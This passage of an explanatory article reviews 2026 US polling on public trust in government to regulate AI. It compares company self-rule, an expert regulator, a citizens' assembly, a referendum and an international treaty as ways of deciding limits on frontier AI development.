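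People have little faith in politicians to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported similar doubts in May. Yet people still want the government to act. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters called federal attention to AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that in October most voters wanted new regulations and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough. A person can consistently think a government is doing a bad job and want it to do a better one. People may also want rules that politicians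 don't run, as the Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for independent safety standards.

Poll results also differ on which level of government people prefer. When the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether federal or state governments should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government. But voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one, according to *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. These are different questions, and someone could trust their state more but think that 50 sets of rules would be unworkable.

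The poll for Bores's group found that voters of both parties wanted the American public to decide AI's future, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. Few people would choose billionaires, so we can learn little from the result about how the public should decide. Bores said in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) that even the questions people are asking about AI "are up for grabs". Having a say could mean electing a legislature that writes a law, serving on a citizens' panel or voting in a referendum, and these would give people very different powers.

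### Five ways to divide the decision

Each arrangement in the table could work in some form. They differ in who estimates the risk, who sets the limit and who can stop a company that exceeds it.

| Arrangement | Estimates the risk | Sets the limit | Can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-rule | Company staff, with some outside evaluators | Company leaders | The company |
| Expert regulator under a legislature | The regulator's scientists | The legislature, or the regulator on its instructions | The regulator, subject to the courts |
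| Citizens' assembly with a defined role | Experts who give evidence | The citizens, as advice or by prior agreement | The government |
| Referendum | Experts and campaigners on each side | The voters | The government |
| Treaty | A joint scientific body | The governments that sign | Each government on its own territory |

Letting AI companies govern themselves is the quickest option. Anthropic could postpone a training run without waiting for Congress, and its staff know more about its models than anyone outside. But the same people estimate the risk, decide how much is acceptable and profit from going ahead. A cautious company also can't stop its competitors from taking risks. OpenAI's proposed shared limits address this problem, but only among companies that join and comply.

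An expert regulator could cover every developer in a country. Its scientists would need access to models before and during training, and it would need enough money to compete with the companies for staff. The legislature could set the limit itself or tell the regulator how to set it, and voters could later remove the legislators. Roughly three quarters of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported regulating AI like medicines, with extensive testing before release. Drug regulators examine a product before sale, but an AI regulator would have to act earlier if the danger could begin inside the laboratory. It might also come to depend on companies for information, as officials have in other industries, and the government could limit its independence.

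A citizens' assembly would be better suited to choosing a limit than to estimating a risk. The South Korean panel on nuclear reactors took about three months, which is roughly the lead that one AI company has over another. An assembly therefore could not review every model, but it could set a limit in advance for a regulator to apply. It would have little effect unless the government had promised to follow its advice or explain publicly why it would not.

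A referendum gives every voter a say and is harder for a government to ignore, but it reduces the decision to a few options written months beforehand. The polls suggest that the result of a vote on banning superintelligence would depend heavily on how the ballot defined it, and new models could make that definition out of date before election day. The United States has no national referendums. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, lets citizens put laws on the ballot, but a company could train its models in another state.

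Only a treaty could limit developers in several countries at once. Lifland thinks one is probably necessary, because he expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, since an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about China and partly about how long safety research will take. If it takes only a year or two, the United States could perhaps slow down alone.

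A treaty would also need a limit that inspectors could check. Governments could count computer chips more easily than they could measure what a model can do, because large data centres are hard to hide. But as researchers learn to train capable models with fewer chips, a fixed limit on chips would allow more dangerous systems. The countries would have to keep agreeing to lower it, and any of them could refuse.
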